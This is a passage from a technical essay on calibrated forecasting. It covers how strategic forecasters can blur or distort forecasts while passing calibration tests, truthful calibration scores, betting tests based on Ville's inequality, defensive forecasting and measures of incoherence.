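| Honest | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Blurred | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Exaggerated | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

It rains on three of the five days with a blurred forecast of 60% and on two of the five with a blurred forecast of 40%. The blurred forecasts therefore match the frequencies exactly, as do the honest ones. The exaggerated forecasts fail at a margin of 0.1, because it rains on only four of the five days when rain is forecast as certain.

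To keep this up indefinitely, the blurring forecaster needs the right mixture. After a wet day she says 60% two times in three and 40% otherwise, and after a dry day she does the reverse. Of the days when she says 60%, two thirds then have an 80% chance of rain and one third have a 20% chance, which averages out at 60%. (In the ten-day table she says 60% on four of the five days after rain. If she always did so, it would rain on 68% of those days in the long run.)

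More generally, the expert can pool days with different true chances and announce the average of each pool. In the long run, a calibrated expert's forecasts must have a distribution that she could produce by pooling, which statisticians call a mean-preserving contraction of the true chances. An expert who knows the true chances can achieve any such distribution that uses finitely many values. If the true chances are always 20% or 80%, she can't regularly forecast 90%, because no pool has that average.

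Suppose the analyst's asset behaves like this weather, with an 80% chance of winning after a win and 20% after a loss. Her client buys whenever she says at least 60%. If she is honest, he buys on half of all days and she earns $10 a day on average. But she can say 60% on every day when the true chance is 80% and on half of the days when it is 20%, and say 20% on the rest. The asset wins on 60% of the days when she says 60% and on 20% of the others, so she passes the test. The client now buys on 75% of days, and she earns an average of $15 a day.

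If he pays 60 cents each time for something worth $1 when the asset wins, he would earn an average of 10 cents a day with honest forecasts. With the blurred forecasts he breaks even, so the analyst's information is worth nothing to him.

This $15 is the most she could earn under Bayesian persuasion. In that model, an informed sender commits in advance to a rule for what she will say in each situation, and the receiver knows the rule and reacts rationally. Without the commitment, he would normally have little reason to believe her. Jain and Perchet's main theorem is that an expert who faces the calibration test earns exactly the persuasion payoff in the long run without any commitment.

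Jain and Perchet also describe an expert that isn't trying to encourage one particular action. It is a financial platform that gains when users spend time looking for more information, but also when precise forecasts improve its reputation. The true chances are 5% and 95%, but for suitable weights on the two aims, the platform does best by announcing 15% and 85%. These forecasts are calibrated but vaguer, so users stay longer.

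The expert doesn't even need to know the exact process. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and Zhang, 2025) studies a sender who learns to predict from past data. The only requirement is that her forecasts be unbiased on the occasions when the receiver takes each action. With a single receiver, their method still does as well for her as if she were a persuader who knew the true distribution.

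### What a trader can earn from blurring

If a forecaster is calibrated, a trader that looks only at the day's price makes nothing on average. A trader that also knows yesterday's weather can expect to make about 27 cents per share every day from the blurred rain forecasts. After a wet day, it buys shares worth 80 cents at an average price of 53.3 cents. After a dry day, it sells shares worth 20 cents at an average price of 46.7 cents.

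If the trader reinvests by the Kelly rule, it typically turns $1 into $6.3 million in about 91 days. Under LIA's own prices, a trader in place 20 with a budget of $1 could never win that much. The unexploitability criterion therefore rules out this kind of blurring if it goes on forever, but allows it for any finite time.

But if the chances of 80% and 20% come from the forecaster's private radar, and no efficient trader could work them out from the published record, then no efficient trader can expect to profit from the blurring, as with the analyst's 70% and 50% days. So standards based on traders remove blurring only where some trader can compute the information that the forecaster withholds. The client could then run that trader himself and would have less need of the forecaster.

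### Clients who learn from experience

A client might ignore the calibration test and learn from his own results. Learners commonly aim to have no regret, which here means that, for each forecast, no single action would have earned the client more on average over the days when he heard it. Jain and Perchet show that a client who takes a calibrated expert at her word has no regret, and they offer this as a justification for using the test. The justification is modest, because the client who breaks even on the analyst's blurred forecasts also has no regret.

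Jain and Perchet then consider a client who, like many standard learning algorithms, mostly takes whichever action would have worked best so far after the same forecast. The expert can always earn the persuasion payoff against such a client. They prove that she can sometimes earn more with an example in which the client has four actions. In the table, the expert's payoff comes first and the client's second.

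| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event doesn't happen | 2, 8 | 0, 7 | 4, 3 | 2, 0 |
| Event happens | 2, 0 | 4, 3 | 0, 7 | 2, 8 |

The client does best with action 1 if the event's chance is below 25%, action 2 from 25% to 50%, action 3 from 50% to 75%, and action 4 above 75%. The true chance is 20% on half the days and 80% on the other half. Under the calibration test, the expert can't average more than 2 a day.

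Against the learner, the expert uses two labels, "low" and "high". For the first half of the game she applies them honestly, so he learns to take action 1 after "low" and action 4 after "high", and she earns 2 a day. Then she swaps the labels. The event now happens 80% of the time after "low", but his average for that label still includes all the earlier days. One eleventh of the way through the second half, that average passes 25% and he switches to action 2, which earns her 4 whenever the event happens, or 3.2 a day on average. The same thing happens in reverse after "high". Over the whole game she averages 28/11, or about 2.55, a day.

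The client averages 5 a day, which is what the best single action after each label would have earned. He therefore has no regret, although honest labels throughout would have earned him 6.4. A calibration test would have protected this client better than learning from results. If the labels had been forecasts of 20% and 80%, the test would have detected the swap, because by the end the event would have followed half of the 20% forecasts.

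### Using up the error margin

All these payoffs are long-run averages, so the first 1,000 days don't affect them. During those days, the size of the error margin matters a great deal. The margins in Jain and Perchet's proof are at least 1 divided by the fourth root of the number of days, or about 0.18 on day 1,000. An analyst who says 60% when the chance is 50% has a gap of about 0.14, because the gap combines her errors on both outcomes ("wins" and "doesn't win"). Barring bad luck, she stays within the margin until about day 2,500.

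An honest forecaster of independent 50% events would have a gap of only about 0.02 on day 1,000. A client who knew the events were independent could therefore set much tighter margins, but any margin that tolerates ordinary bad luck also leaves the forecaster some room to distort its forecasts.

In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) work out the best forecasts for a forecaster with her own aims when her average calibration error is limited and her payoff depends only on the forecast. These forecasts overstate high chances, understate low ones, and are exactly right in between, though either outer range may be empty. Feng and Tang also give an efficient algorithm for calculating them.

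If the test allows an average error of 2 percentage points, the analyst whose asset wins 20% or 80% of the time can say 60% on more of the 20% days. Her client then buys on 80% of days instead of 75%, and her income rises from $15 to $16 a day. If the test allows an error of 10 points, she can say 60% every day and earn $20. This pattern of errors doesn't prove that she has a motive, since Feng and Tang point out that neural networks often show similar errors at the extremes.

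### Scores that reward misreporting

A forecaster without any commission may also misreport to get a good calibration score. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a score truthful if a forecaster who knows the true chances gets the lowest expected penalty, or close to it, by reporting them. The paper finds that under almost all the common scores, she can get a much lower expected penalty by misreporting.

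One example divides the days into blocks of three. In each block the first result is a fair coin toss, the second is always 0, and the third is always 1. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. After 300 days she has said 50% about 100 tosses, and the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about four. Most calibration scores penalise her for this difference, although it is due to chance.

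A strategic forecaster can avoid the penalty. She also says 50% about the toss. If it comes up 1, she says 50% again on the second day, when she knows the result will be 0. If it comes up 0, she is honest on the second day and says 50% on the third, when she knows the result will be 1. Each block then has two forecasts of 50%, exactly one of which is followed by a 1, so her record is perfectly calibrated. But she has said 50% on 100 days when she was certain of the result. A trader that knew the pattern would make 50 cents per share on each of those days.

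We can read many calibration scores as the profit of a trader chosen in hindsight. Smooth calibration error, for instance, is the most a trader could have won by buying or selling up to one share a day, if its order depended only on the price and changed gradually with it. In the example, the best such trader wins about $4 from the honest forecaster and nothing from the strategic one, because a trader that looks only at the price can't use the pattern of days.

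The problem also arises outside contrived examples. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that for any independent events whose chances stay away from 0% and 100%, an honest forecaster's smooth calibration error grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of days, while some strategic forecaster's error grows only like a power of the logarithm of that number.

Squared error, by contrast, is always lowest for honest forecasts. But it gives a perfect forecaster of fair coins a penalty of 0.25 on every toss, so a high total doesn't show that a forecaster is miscalibrated. Haghtalab and colleagues wanted a score that is also complete, meaning that the average daily penalty tends to zero for accurate forecasts, and sound, meaning that it doesn't for systematically wrong ones.

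The proposed solution is to toss a coin for each day, calculate the smooth calibration error only on the days that come up heads, and average over all possible series of tosses. The strategic forecaster can still balance each day that has a 50-50 outcome with a false forecast of 50% on another day, but the two days often don't both count. In the 300-day example, the honest and strategic forecasters have exactly the same expected penalty, about 2.8. In general, the honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a constant multiple of the lowest any forecaster could achieve, though the theorem doesn't give a value for the constant.

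A truthful score creates no incentive to misreport, but it leaves outside incentives in place. Blurred forecasts are calibrated, so their penalty under this score also grows only like the square root of the number of days. The analyst's extra commissions grow in proportion to the number of days, so they eventually exceed the total charge for the penalty, however high the fixed charge per unit.

### Scores based on clients' losses

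Smooth calibration error doesn't limit how much a client can lose by acting on the forecasts, because a tiny change in a forecast can change what he does. U-calibration, a score that does limit this loss, is the largest regret that any client could have from following the forecasts, compared with acting on one fixed forecast every day. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, found that U-calibration encourages forecasters to exaggerate their uncertainty.

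Suppose 500 events each have a 20% chance of happening and another 500 each have an 80% chance. An honest forecaster expects 400 of the second group to happen, but the actual number typically differs from this by about nine. If only 391 happen, a client who buys at 79 cents whenever the forecast is above 79% loses money, and his regret at having bought counts against the forecaster even though she was honest.

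A forecaster who says 40% and 60% instead has almost no such risk. Clients act on her 60% forecasts only if they can buy at less than 60 cents, and those events happen about 80% of the time. A client who can buy at 70 cents never buys. He would have made about $50 with honest forecasts, but the score compares him only with clients who act on the same forecast every day, and their best choice at that price is also never to buy. The hedging forecaster's expected penalty therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of days, while the honest forecaster's grows like the square root. Counting a random half of the days doesn't help, because hedging doesn't rely on balancing earlier results.

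Qiao and Zhao propose a different score, step calibration error. It is the most a trader could have won by choosing in hindsight a cutoff and whether to buy or sell, then trading one share every time the price was at or below the cutoff. The hedging forecaster prices 500 claims worth 20 cents at 40 cents, so this trader wins about $100 from her. The trader typically wins about a tenth as much from the honest forecaster. The score also limits clients' regret, and if it is computed on a random half of the days, it is truthful up to a constant factor for independent events.

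They prove that when events depend on earlier results, no complete score can both limit clients' regret and be truthful. In their counterexample, the first event has a 50% chance. After each result, the next chance moves up if the event happened and down if it didn't, and each move is half the size of the last. Every event with a chance below the final value therefore happened, and every event with a chance above it didn't, so a client who used that value as his cutoff would have been wrong every time. As a result, an honest forecaster's penalty grows in proportion to the number of days, while a forecaster who says 50% every day does far better.

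Real chances are unlikely to line up so precisely. If each true chance includes random noise spread over a range of width c, then step calibration on a random half of the days is truthful up to a factor of order √ln(1/c), plus a term that grows only like a power of a logarithm. Leaving out the unspecified constant, √ln(1/c) is about 2.1 when c is one percentage point and about 3.7 when c is a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

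### Why no score is exactly truthful

Haghtalab and colleagues left open whether a complete and sound score could be exactly truthful, not just truthful up to a constant factor. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, proved that no such score can be exactly truthful if the forecaster sees each result before her next forecast, even if the events are independent.

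Suppose the results on the first ten days are fair coin tosses, the results on the next ten are certain to be 1, and the score ignores the order of the days. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten tosses come up 0. An honest forecaster would then have ten forecasts of 50%, none of which came true. If she instead keeps saying 50% on the last ten days, half of her 50% forecasts come true and her record looks perfect. Any score that can tell good records from bad ones must give this record a lower penalty than the honest one. She can therefore lower her expected penalty by forecasting honestly except when all ten tosses come up 0, and in that case saying 50% on the last ten days.

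If the order of the days matters, the proof changes a calibrated record into a miscalibrated one, one day at a time. The expected penalty must rise at some step, and that step identifies a day and a history after which the forecaster can lower its expected penalty with a false forecast.

This guarantees only a tiny gain. For fair coins over 100 days, the gain is about 3 × 10^-32 times the difference between the expected penalties for the two kinds of record. Better examples guarantee a larger gain, and Gokul and colleagues show that the largest gain from misreporting must shrink more slowly than any exponential as the number of days T grows. But they also construct an approximately truthful score that comes close to this limit. It subtracts an allowance for bad luck from the smooth calibration error, counts any negative result as zero, and adds a small multiple of the average squared error.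 Under this score, the honest forecaster's expected penalty exceeds the lowest possible by a fraction that shrinks almost exponentially in T.

The allowance has to be large when the record is short. If the allowance and the weight on squared error are both T to the power −1/4, their inequalities show that, for a close relative of smooth calibration error, an honest forecaster's expected penalty after 1,000 days is at most about 0.8% above the lowest possible. But the allowance is still about 18 percentage points on that day. An analyst who says 60% when the chance is 50% stays below it until about day 10,000, and until then only the squared-error term penalizes her distortion, raising her penalty by about 4%. With a power of −1/3 instead, the allowance falls to 10 points by day 1,000, so she starts to exceed it about then, and an honest forecaster's expected penalty on that day is still at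 most about 2.5% above the lowest possible.

A forecaster can repair her record only if she sees some results before she finishes forecasting. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that a measure can be exactly truthful, complete and sound for forecasts made as a batch. An auditor could therefore ask the forecaster for forecasts on 1,000 assets on the same day, before any results come out. She could still make them less informative, because a complete measure gives calibrated forecasts an average penalty that tends to zero as the batch grows, however little information they contain.

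## What do finite-sample betting tests guarantee?

A betting test limits the risk, in finite time, of failing an accurate forecaster or passing an inaccurate one. If the client running the test chooses a false-alarm rate of 5%, a forecaster who reports the true chances has at most a 5% chance of ever failing, however long the test runs and however often the client checks it. A forecaster who gives 50% to events that happen 60% of the time can expect to fail after about 150 questions. The test is the closest finite counterpart of the unexploitability criterion, since under both, forecasts are measured by what a trader could win from them.

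### Betting from a capital of $1

Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk based their theory, game-theoretic probability, on a game between a forecaster and a trader. In each round the forecaster posts a price p for a claim, and the trader orders s shares (a negative s is a sale). The claim then turns out true (y = 1) or false (y = 0), and the trader's capital changes by s(y − p). The trader starts with $1 and may not place an order that could take the capital below zero. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer use the capital to measure how badly the forecaster has done so far.

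The criterion allows traders budgets of any size, and a forecaster fails it only if a trader can win an unlimited amount. In a betting test, every trader has a budget of $1, and winnings of $19 may be enough to reject the forecaster. The test also counts money only when a claim resolves, whereas the criterion includes the value of open shares in every plausible world.

The test must ban borrowing. Otherwise, a gambler who doubles his stake after each loss would be practically certain to reach $20, even against perfect forecasts of a fair coin.

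### Why an honest forecaster rarely fails

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the forecasts are right, a trader who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars, which is $20 when α is 5%.

To see why, note that correct prices make every bet fair, so the trader's average capital after n rounds is $1 whatever its strategy. Now let it stop betting as soon as it has $20. Its bets are still fair, so its average capital is still $1. In the cases where it has stopped by round n, it has at least $20, and in all other cases it has at least zero. Therefore

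1 ≥ 20 × (probability that it has stopped by round n),

and this probability is at most 5%. The same limit holds for every n, so the probability of ever reaching $20 is also at most 5%.

Ordinary significance tests have no such protection. They assume that the number of forecasts is fixed in advance, and a client who recomputes a 5% test after every result will eventually reject even a perfect forecaster. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, point out that people usually evaluate forecasts when they start to worry about them, not at a time fixed in advance.

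Bets can test a forecaster as well as any other statistical test can. Ville also showed that if the forecasts give a set of outcomes a probability below ε, some betting strategy ends up with more than 1/ε dollars whenever one of those outcomes happens. So anyone who would reject the forecaster after some unlikely pattern can bet on that pattern instead.

### Reading the capital as evidence

Shafer's *Testing by betting* (2021) proposes that scientists report the factor by which a bet multiplied the money risked. It suggests that a factor of 5 might deserve attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. In one example, a weather forecaster decides on a whim each day whether to forecast rain or temperature. A doubter starts with $1, bets against the forecasts, and never risks more than he has. If he has $1,000 after a year or two, he has a convincing case against the forecaster, even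 though he had no plan at the start.

A trader's capital also compares two sets of probabilities. Suppose the analyst says 60% and a trader who believes 50% bets by the Kelly rule. Each true claim multiplies the trader's capital by 0.5/0.6, and each false one by 0.5/0.4. If 50 of 100 claims come true, the trader turns $1 into about $7.70, and those results are also 7.7 times as likely at 50% as at 60%. Shafer shows that any bet that is fair at the forecaster's prices and can't lose more than its stake pays the ratio of some rival probabilities to hers, whether or not the bettor had a rival theory in mind.

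Statisticians call a payoff an e-value if it is never negative and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. An e-process is a running score that is an e-value whenever the user decides to stop. A trader's capital is an e-process, and e-processes can also test hypotheses with many versions, such as "every true chance is within two points of the forecast". A tester can run a separate trader against each version and record only the lowest capital at each moment. Whichever version is true, the record never exceeds the capital of the trader betting against it, so Ville's inequality still applies. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, note that for some hypotheses an e-process can grow even though no process that is a fair or losing game under every version ever can.

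In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) constructed e-values for calibration. In simulations, these detected bad forecasts about as well as older tests that work only for a fixed number of forecasts. Grob and colleagues applied the method to monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Simple models mostly passed, but Bayesian vector autoregressions, which are more elaborate, were overconfident. For the United States they failed mostly around the financial crisis of 2008, and for the euro area mostly when inflation jumped after the pandemic.

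A test of the whole record can miss such episodes, because forecasts that are too low for a while and then too high may look fine on average. In a running test, if a trader reached $20 in the second year, the forecaster has failed even if the trader later loses everything, because Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the trader's capital ever reaches a given level.

### How much distortion a test permits

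A trader that knows the true chance t and faces a price p does best in the long run with the Kelly rule. The logarithm of its capital then grows on average, per question, by

D = t ln(t/p) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − p)).

This quantity is the relative entropy between the truth and the forecast. The capital reaches 1/α dollars when its logarithm reaches ln(1/α), which takes ln(1/α)/D questions at the expected growth rate D. For a threshold of $20, ln(1/α) is about 3.

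| True chance | Forecast | Expected log growth per question | Questions to reach $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.0201 | about 149 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.0204 | about 147 |
| 52% | 50% | 0.00080 | about 3,700 |
| 58% | 60% | 0.00083 | about 3,600 |

A distortion one fifth as large takes 25 times as long to detect. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms increases detection time much less. If the forecaster gives 50% to events that have a 60% chance of happening, detection takes about 229 questions at a false-alarm rate of 1% and about 343 at a rate of 0.1%.

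These figures are estimates based on expected growth, and actual results can differ a lot by luck. In the first row, roughly one trader in six reaches $20 within 60 questions, and about one in ten still hasn't reached it after 300.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that any test with false-alarm rate α that is certain to detect the distortion eventually needs at least ln(1/α)/D independent observations on average. Every such test therefore lets the forecaster distort for a while, because the distortion is hard to distinguish from chance at first.

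The analyst who says 60% when she believes 50% can therefore expect to fail after about 147 questions, having collected about $2,900 in commissions. Under the criterion, she could collect $20,000 over 1,000 days, or any larger finite amount. She can collect much more than $2,900 before failing the test if she lies only about claims whose chance is just below 60%, the level at which her client buys. On claims with a 58% chance, she adds only two points, so she can tell about 3,600 lies and collect $72,000 before the trader reaches $20.

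The forecaster can also stop misreporting before she fails the test. If she can see the trader's capital, she might say 60% instead of 50% until the trader has $15, which takes about 133 claims, and be honest from then on. A trader that knows the true probabilities has no reason to bet against honest prices, so its capital stays at $15 and she never fails.

We can also turn the calculation round and ask how large a constant distortion d survives T questions. Near 50%, D is about 2d², which gives

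d ≈ √(ln(1/α)/(2T)).

The tolerated distortion per forecast falls as 1/√T, but the total over all T forecasts grows as √T. This total is what a trader could expect to win by selling one share of every claim. The table shows both for true chances of 50%. The last column is for a trader that starts with 1/2²⁰ of the test's capital.

| Questions | Tolerated distortion per forecast | Total over all forecasts | Per forecast, if the trader starts with 1/2²⁰ of the capital |
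|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.1 points | $12 | 26.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | $39 | 9.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | $122 | 2.9 points |

These are also expected-growth estimates. The limits are tighter in percentage points for unlikely events. Over 1,000 claims that each have a 5% chance of being true, a forecaster can report at most about 7%.

### When the trader has to find the distortion

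Usually nobody knows in advance how a forecaster will distort its forecasts, so the auditor has to divide the $1 among several strategies. Their total capital still obeys Ville's inequality, but each strategy starts with less. A strategy with a weight of 1/2²⁰ starts with about a ten-thousandth of a cent and has to multiply it by 21 million to bring the total to $20 on its own. For 50% forecasts of 60% events, that raises the number of questions needed from 149 to about 840. As with LIA's ceilings, reinvesting keeps the slowdown moderate, so a test with a million rival strategies takes less than six times as long.

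A trader can also learn how much to bet. In *Sequential optimizing strategy in multi-dimensional bounded forecasting games*, Kumon, Takemura and Takeuchi (2009) studied a trader that always bets the fraction of its capital that would have done best in the rounds so far. Its log capital falls behind that of the best fixed fraction in hindsight by an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

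Another method is to spread the capital over all possible betting fractions and leave it there. If an auditor spreads it evenly and the forecaster always says 50%, the same kind of estimate gives about 280 questions to detect a true chance of 60% and about 9,200 to detect 52%, compared with 149 and 3,700 for a trader that knew the truth. The delay is proportionally larger at 52% because an even spread puts very little capital on the small bets that suit small distortions.

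Orabona (2026), in *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs*, worked out which way of spreading is best. As the false-alarm rate tends to zero, the best achievable expected time is

[ln(1/α) + ln ln(1/β)] / D,

where β is the size of the ideal bet, and the second term counts as zero when the ideal bet is large. To achieve this, the auditor must concentrate enough capital around a bet of zero. With an even spread the test can take arbitrarily many times longer when the distortion is small. For the 52% events, the formula gives about 4,900 questions, although a false-alarm rate of 5% is hardly close to zero and the true figure may be higher.

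A trader's profit also depends on what it can observe. Against the blurred rain forecasts, a trader that knows yesterday's weather would expect to reach $20 in about 17 days, while one that looks only at prices would never profit. *Bet on Features* (2026) develops betting tests of this kind for forecasts of quantiles, such as the level that a quantity will stay below nine times in ten. The weakest version tests the forecasts on their own, and the strongest tests them against a list of observable features.

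### Prices that a known strategy cannot beat

All these calculations assume that the forecaster doesn't adapt to the test. Vovk and colleagues prove that a forecaster who knows the trader's strategy can keep the trader's capital from ever growing, even if she knows nothing about the events, as long as the trader's orders vary continuously with her price.

The proof uses the one-claim version of MarketMaker's search. The forecaster posts a price at which the trader orders nothing. If no such price exists, she posts $1 against a trader that buys at every price and $0 against one that sells at every price. Vovk and colleagues call this defensive forecasting.

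*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the argument to many prices at once. This extension corresponds to the step where Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's theorem. *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces the basic result to Akimichi Takemura's 2004 lemma and compares it with Leonid Levin's older lemma about tests of randomness.

A defensive forecaster has an easier task than MarketMaker because she faces a single strategy and one result at a time, while MarketMaker must handle a growing mixture of traders and claims that may stay unresolved for years. She can therefore hold her opponent to $1, whereas LIA's bound for a single trader can be millions of dollars.

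A strategic forecaster can use this method to pass a weak test with worthless forecasts. Suppose the auditor tests only whether her forecasts are right on average, so the trader's orders depend on past results and not on today's price. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that one defensive method then amounts to repeating the previous result as a forecast of 0% or 100%. After 1,000 days, the average forecast is within a tenth of a percentage point of the event's actual frequency, but if the event is a fair coin flip, about half of the forecasts are wrong.

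The analyst may also have a choice of safe prices. If a trader buys below 50 cents, sells above 60 and does nothing in between, she can forecast 60% every day without losing money. An auditor can address this by hiding the strategy from her, or by including so many strategies that the only safe prices are good forecasts. Vovk and colleagues did the second with a mixture of traders, each of which bets only when the price is close to a particular value. On 1,000 simulated coin tosses, the resulting forecasts were almost the same as those of a standard rule based on past frequencies. When 1,000 zeros followed, the forecasts fell fairly quickly.

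The continuity assumption weakens the guarantee here too. Every definite forecast of the earlier claim that is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents, a well-known example from the statistician Philip Dawid, is wrong by at least 50 points. A defensive forecaster's prices for it approach 50 cents, and a trader whose orders vary continuously with the price has to place nearly the same order just below 50 cents as just above it. If the trader's orders may jump, the forecaster has to randomise. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) shows that a random choice between at most two prices is enough for yes-or-no claims, as long as the trader can't see the draw before betting.

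### Guarantees against many rivals

A defensive forecaster can handle N strategies by treating them as one trader that starts with $1 and gives each strategy $1/N. The trader's total capital never exceeds $1, so no strategy ever multiplies its share by more than N.

We can restate this as a limit on regret, here the forecaster's total penalty minus that of the best of N rival forecasters. If the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, her regret against a rival equals the log growth in wealth of a trader who believes that rival and bets by the Kelly rule. Perdomo and Recht give an algorithm whose regret never exceeds ln N on this score, or ½ ln N on squared error, regardless of the number of questions or their results. For many other scores, the best general bound they discuss grows with the number of questions T, in proportion to √(T ln N).

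With a million rivals, the limit on regret under squared error is about 6.9. Suppose one of them always reports the true chance of 50%. A forecaster who says 60% adds 0.01 to her expected regret on each question, so she would reach the limit after about 690 questions. With ten rivals, she would reach it after about 115.

These limits apply to forecasters that run the algorithm. An honest expert who ignores her rivals can exceed ln N through bad luck, but by Ville's inequality, her regret on the logarithmic score never exceeds ln(20N) with probability at least 95%. So a client who wants to avoid rejecting honest experts needs to allow only ln 20, or about 3, more regret than the algorithm guarantees.

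The rivals can include every weighted combination of a set of simple predictors. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) uses defensive forecasting to compete with all of them. Its guarantee on squared error holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chooses in response to the forecasts. A second guarantee is that the error approaches zero if the simple predictors consistently do better than chance.

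### How strict can a calibration standard be?

A client might instead demand a small calibration error, measured here as a total number of events rather than a daily average. How small a total could any forecaster guarantee over T questions if an opponent chooses the events?

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can keep the expected total error to the order of T to the power 2/3, where T is the number of questions. The exponent comes from balancing two sources of error. If she uses only m evenly spaced forecasts, rounding the probabilities to these values adds at most about T/m to the total, and luck adds about √(T/m) at each value, or √(mT) altogether. These two amounts are equal when m is the cube root of T, and each is then T to the power 2/3. For 1,000 questions, this gives about ten different forecasts and a total error of about 100, or ten percentage points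 per forecast, apart from an unknown constant.

Nobody improved the exponent for more than two decades. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) proved that a lower exponent is possible, without giving its value, and *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) achieved this with an efficient algorithm. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, gave the first explicit figure, 0.66294. For 1,000 questions, $T^{2/3}$ is 100 and $T^{0.66294}$ is about 97, so the practical difference is small.

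In the other direction, *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* shows that an opponent can force every forecaster's calibration error to at least the order of $T^{0.54389}$, even without reacting to the forecasts. Both bounds come from a two-player game on a row of cells. The first player points to an empty cell, and the second writes a plus or a minus there and may erase any minus to its left and any plus to its right. Each sign represents a bias in past forecasts, either too high or too low, and erasing it represents later forecasts correcting that bias. The fewer signs the second player can leave in the row, the smaller the calibration error a forecaster can guarantee.

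So if a client wants a standard that some forecaster could meet whatever happens, he can't demand a total error much below T^0.54. Leaving constants aside, that is about 43 on 1,000 questions, or four percentage points per forecast on average. An expert who knows the true chances needs less allowance, since her only errors come from luck. Smooth calibration is also less demanding, because it ignores tiny differences between forecasts. Perdomo and Recht describe a defensive forecaster whose smooth calibration error never exceeds 2√T, or about 63 on 1,000 questions.

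### What the test needs

A betting test requires each bet to be fixed before its result is known. As Shafer points out, the trader can still choose the bets one at a time and change strategy along the way. But if an auditor picks a strategy after seeing the results, its winnings aren't evidence against the forecaster. If a forecaster prices 20 claims at 50 cents each, then for any set of results there is some strategy that would have turned $1 into more than $1 million. An auditor who keeps his strategy secret should therefore leave a sealed copy with someone else before the results come out.

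The test also depends on results, so it can't assess the prices of claims that never resolve, even when those prices contradict each other. Late results weaken it. Suppose a forecaster publishes a forecast every month for the month a year ahead. Twelve forecasts are always open, so a trader can't simply reinvest its winnings from one forecast in the next. Grob and colleagues describe a correction in which 12 traders each bet on every twelfth forecast. The auditor averages the highest capital each trader has reached and multiplies the threshold by e·ln 12, which raises it from $20 to about $135.

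If the forecaster says 60% when the chance is 50%, and all 12 traders' wealth grows at the expected rate, each trader needs about 240 forecasts, or 240 years. If results arrived within the month, a single trader would need about 12 years. The luckiest trader would raise the average enough before 240 years, but probably not within a century. This correction is cautious because it allows for any dependence between forecasts with overlapping periods.

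A client who knows when he will stop can do better than the Kelly rule. Suppose he will decide after 100 questions, and the forecaster says 50% for events that have a 60% chance of happening. A Kelly trader has about a 40% chance of reaching $20 by then. An ordinary test that rejects the forecaster if at least 59 of the 100 events happen has a false-alarm rate below 5% and detects the distortion about 62% of the time. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) studies how a trader should change its bets as a deadline approaches, and cites a proof that one can make such fixed-length tests valid at any time without losing power. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) instead lets the user put a value on early detection. It shows that when there is only one possible truth and one possible distortion, a suitable betting strategy does as well as any other e-process.

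## How is arbitrage measured in a single set of forecasts?

If a forecaster's prices contradict each other, an auditor can measure the contradiction by calculating how much a trader could be certain to win for each dollar at stake. The auditor doesn't need to know any outcomes, so the method works as well for forecasts about 2040 as for forecasts about tomorrow. But it tests only whether the forecasts fit together, so a forecaster who distorts all related forecasts in a consistent way gets a perfect score.

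A Dutch book gives the trader a guaranteed profit, called arbitrage. It is impossible against a finite set of forecasts exactly when the set is coherent, meaning that a single assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes could have produced all the forecasts.

### Dividing the profit by the stakes

Suppose a forecaster prices a claim and its negation at 60 cents each. A trader that sells her one share of each collects $1.20 and will owe exactly $1, so it makes 20 cents whatever happens. If it sells her 100,000 shares of each, it makes $20,000 from the same two prices. The raw profit therefore doesn't measure her mistake.

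Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, divide the guaranteed profit by the size of the bets. They measure each bet separately because the trader's combined position carries no risk. On each share sold at 60 cents, the trader could lose 40 cents and the forecaster could lose 60, so together they have $1 at risk. The table shows how the result depends on the divisor.

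| What we divide the 20 cents by | Amount | Degree of incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at risk on both bets | $2.00 | 10% |
| Everything at risk on the larger bet | $1.00 | 20% |
| The trader's possible losses on both bets | $0.80 | 25% |
| The forecaster's possible losses on both bets | $1.20 | about 17% |

Schervish and colleagues work out the 10% and the 20%, and the other two figures follow from their definitions. In each case the trader does best by selling equal numbers of the two shares. If it sells 1.5 times as many of one as of the other, it no longer has a guaranteed profit.

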